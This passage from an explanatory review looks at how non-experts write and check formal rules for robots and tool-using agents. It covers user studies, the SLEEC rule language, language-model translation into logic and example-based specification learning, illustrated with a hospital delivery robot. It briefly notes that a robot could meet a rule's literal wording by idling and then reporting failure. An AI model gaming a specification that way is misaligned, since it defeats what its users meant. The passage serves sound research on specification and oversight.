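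A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make people examine the rules more closely. Its 55 participants judged ten rules in a similar game, this time with two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One group only read the rules. The other two had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule before calling it good, or one losing path before calling it bad. For one of these two groups, a runtime monitor rejected any path that broke the rule.

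| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant. Without the monitor, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rule they were meant to follow. When a rule was bad, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to find winning paths that obeyed it, but missed the losing path that also obeyed it. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine a suicidal robot that was trying to get caught.

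A nurse knows her ward far better than these participants knew the grid, and she would have more than a few minutes for each rule. But "Look after ward A properly" lacks the exact definition that winning had in the game. The bias towards approval is the most worrying result for conformance checking, because a rule that is too permissive produces no failed tests to alert anyone.

### Rules that their authors were willing to break

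A user can also write exactly the rule she meant, then change her mind when she sees how much travel time it adds. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules on the map of a simulated factory, where a robot carried materials. Each person drew between 10 and 38 rules, marking roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. A program then showed them up to 20 pairs of paths, with the travel time of each path and the rules it broke. Each pair compared the best path so far, starting with the one that followed all their rules, with a new alternative.

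The program assumes that every rule has a price in time. Suppose the nurse has told her robot to avoid the corridor past the isolation ward. The detour takes 7 minutes and the forbidden corridor takes 4. If w is the number of minutes the rule is worth to her, the program assumes that she compares

**7 with 4 + w.**

If she picks the forbidden corridor, w is at most 3, and if she picks the detour, w is at least 3. Further choices narrow the range without her having to name a number.

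Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. On average, they accepted an alternative in 44% of the choices, and for 62% of the transport tasks they gave up the original path at some point. The tasks had taken 81% longer under the original rules than they would have with no rules, and this fell to 55% after the choices. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept more alternatives, and almost half the participants wanted to edit their rules during the process.

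An agent may therefore fail a check against a rule like these while behaving as the rule's author would prefer. But the study doesn't justify letting a robot decide for itself to break rules. The participants turned down more than half of the alternatives, in some cases because a path broke an important rule along with a minor one. They also knew that the robot avoided obstacles anyway and that the rules were only "meant to guide" it, so they had little reason to treat any of them as a safety rule. Four of the 31 participants made choices that no fixed set of weights on the rules could explain.

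It would be reasonable to treat each of the nurse's rules as binding until she waives it, and to ask her early which ones she would never waive. The tester should then report each broken rule along with what the robot gained by breaking it, because the nurse may let the robot ignore a slower zone to save three minutes but not to save ten seconds.

### Rules from lawyers and ethicists

The best evidence that people outside computer science can help to produce usable formal rules comes from Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They abbreviate these requirements to SLEEC. Lawyers and ethicists helped to identify rules for two machines, a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people get dressed. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists also helped to design the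 language in which the rules are written. One of the drone's rules is:

**when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35**

CameraStart is the trigger, and SoundAlarm is the required response. Each "unless" introduces a condition under which the rule changes. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, because a loud alarm close to them is antisocial. If the temperature is above 35 °C, there is probably a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy, so the drone may film without sounding the alarm or flying home. A rule can also set a deadline with "within" and give an alternative for a missed deadline with "otherwise".

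This format can express the condition that the nurse's diagram couldn't, that the robot should deliver if it can and report failure otherwise:

**when RequestA then DeliverA within 15 minutes unless routeBlocked then ReportFailure**

As with the input ?blocked, somebody still has to define "routeBlocked". The nurse also has to choose the right word. If she wrote "DeliverA within 15 minutes otherwise ReportFailure", a robot could satisfy the specification by standing still for 15 minutes and then reporting failure.

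The check has three steps:

1. A program translates the rules into tock-CSP, a formal language for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of each unit of time.
2. It looks for conflicts between rules and for redundant rules. The experts revise the rules and repeat the step until no problems remain.
3. The developers supply a model of the machine in the same language, and a verification program called FDR checks whether the model refines the rules, which roughly means that it does nothing the rules exclude.

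For example, two drone rules both require an alarm when the camera starts near a person, but only one sets a two-second limit. The rule without the limit is redundant because any drone that obeys the stricter rule also obeys it. The nurse could resolve a conflict, such as the one between delivering to ward A and staying out of it during a quarantine, by adding an "unless" clause to the delivery rule.

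Rules can be consistent without expressing what their authors meant. The drone examples include the two-second alarm rule, the rule quoted above and a third that forbids flying home for five minutes after an alarm. Suppose the camera starts with a person nearby on a cool day. The drone can satisfy the literal wording of all three rules by sounding the alarm at once and flying home six minutes later. But the quoted rule sends the drone home to spare that person the alarm. Getir Yaman and colleagues present the rules as separate illustrations, and they warn that combined rules can have subtle meanings and interact unexpectedly.

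They also report that their experts strongly preferred this syntax to the alternatives, mainly because rules with several exceptions were easier to read. That is encouraging, but participants in the capture-the-flag experiment also preferred the English version of the rules and did no better with it. The procedure is a more convincing advantage. Several experts write the rules together, a program finds contradictions, and the experts try again, whereas a nurse working alone has none of this support.

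The third step covers only models, which engineers write by hand or generate from a diagram of the control software. A neural policy has no such diagram, so somebody would first have to build an over-approximation of its behaviour.

### Language models as translators

The nurse could describe her rule in plain words and have a language model write the formula. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate plain-English policies into the rules that Agent-C enforces on tool-using agents.

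Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning of the original. The figure may be too pessimistic for the nurse, because her rules are shorter than a PDDL description of a whole planning problem. Newer models may also do better, since their search for studies ended in May 2026. But most of the translations were valid PDDL, so a program would accept even ones that changed the meaning and then verify the wrong thing, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

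Such errors are easy to overlook even in a careful paper. Kamath and colleagues discuss a policy that requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before any task. The formal rule they give for it covers only looking up an order and accepts only email. Other rules could cover the other tasks, but this one would still block a customer who gave a correct name and zip code.

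*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction to provide a statistical guarantee for translations into LTL. With such a guarantee, a hospital could know that, say, 95% of translations of similar instructions are right, but not whether the translation of the nurse's rule about sleeping patients is among the other 5%.

Somebody therefore has to check the translation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about LIMP, a system that turns spoken or written instructions into LTL and plans a robot's movements from the formula. The plan is correct only relative to the translation, the places and objects that the system matched to the user's words, and its model of the robot's actions, so the user has to inspect both the formula and the matches. If LIMP wrongly matched "the ward by the lift" to ward B, the robot would take the parcel there even if the formula were otherwise correct.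 Dagstuhl's *Specification Engineering*, a report on a seminar of software researchers, likewise concludes that specifications written by language models will need new validation methods.

A translator removes the task in which Greenman and colleagues found the most errors, but users must still do the task at which participants in the capture-the-flag experiments did little better than guessing.

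### Asking the user about examples

Teaching people to read formulas is one remedy. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues have built an online tutor around the common misconceptions, and suggest that tools warn users when a formula matches a known mistake. *Tempus fugit* (2026) is a computer game that teaches players to read simple temporal logic, though its designers say it cannot replace a course.

A more promising remedy for the nurse is not to show her formulas at all. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only labels example traces as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates the candidate formulas that disagree with it, much as the robot's answers eliminated candidate descriptions in *Asking the Right Questions*. Suppose the nurse says "bring a parcel to ward B", and a program considers three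 meanings:

| Run | Exactly one | At least one | At most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| one delivery | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| two deliveries | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
| no delivery | ruled out | ruled out | allowed |

Asking her about the first run doesn't narrow the choice, because all three candidates allow it. If she rejects the second and the third, only "exactly one" remains. When every question halves the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to choose among 1,000.

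People seem better at judging single runs than whole rules. In the later study of misconceptions, groups that knew LTL misjudged whether a trace satisfied a formula in 2% to 8% of answers, and novices did so in 20% to 27%. The nurse's task should be even easier, because she compares the run with what she wants and doesn't have to read a formula.

The choice of runs to show people matters. Hurley and colleagues suggest edge cases, which meet the rule but may violate the intention behind it. A program could find candidates by searching for varied runs with a robustness close to zero, which only just satisfy the rule. If the nurse has asked for 0.2 m between the robot and any bed, she might see the robot pass 0.21 m from a bed at full speed while a patient's arm hangs over the side. She would probably object and realise that the rule also needs a speed limit. Siu and colleagues propose letting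 people choose between several rules, since people who have to compare rules can't simply approve the first one they see. Neither group has tested its suggestion.

A program can use labels only to choose among the candidates it considers. The vocabulary also limits which rules it can produce, as it does with learned descriptions. If the traces don't record whether a patient was asleep, no number of labels will produce a rule against waking a sleeping patient.
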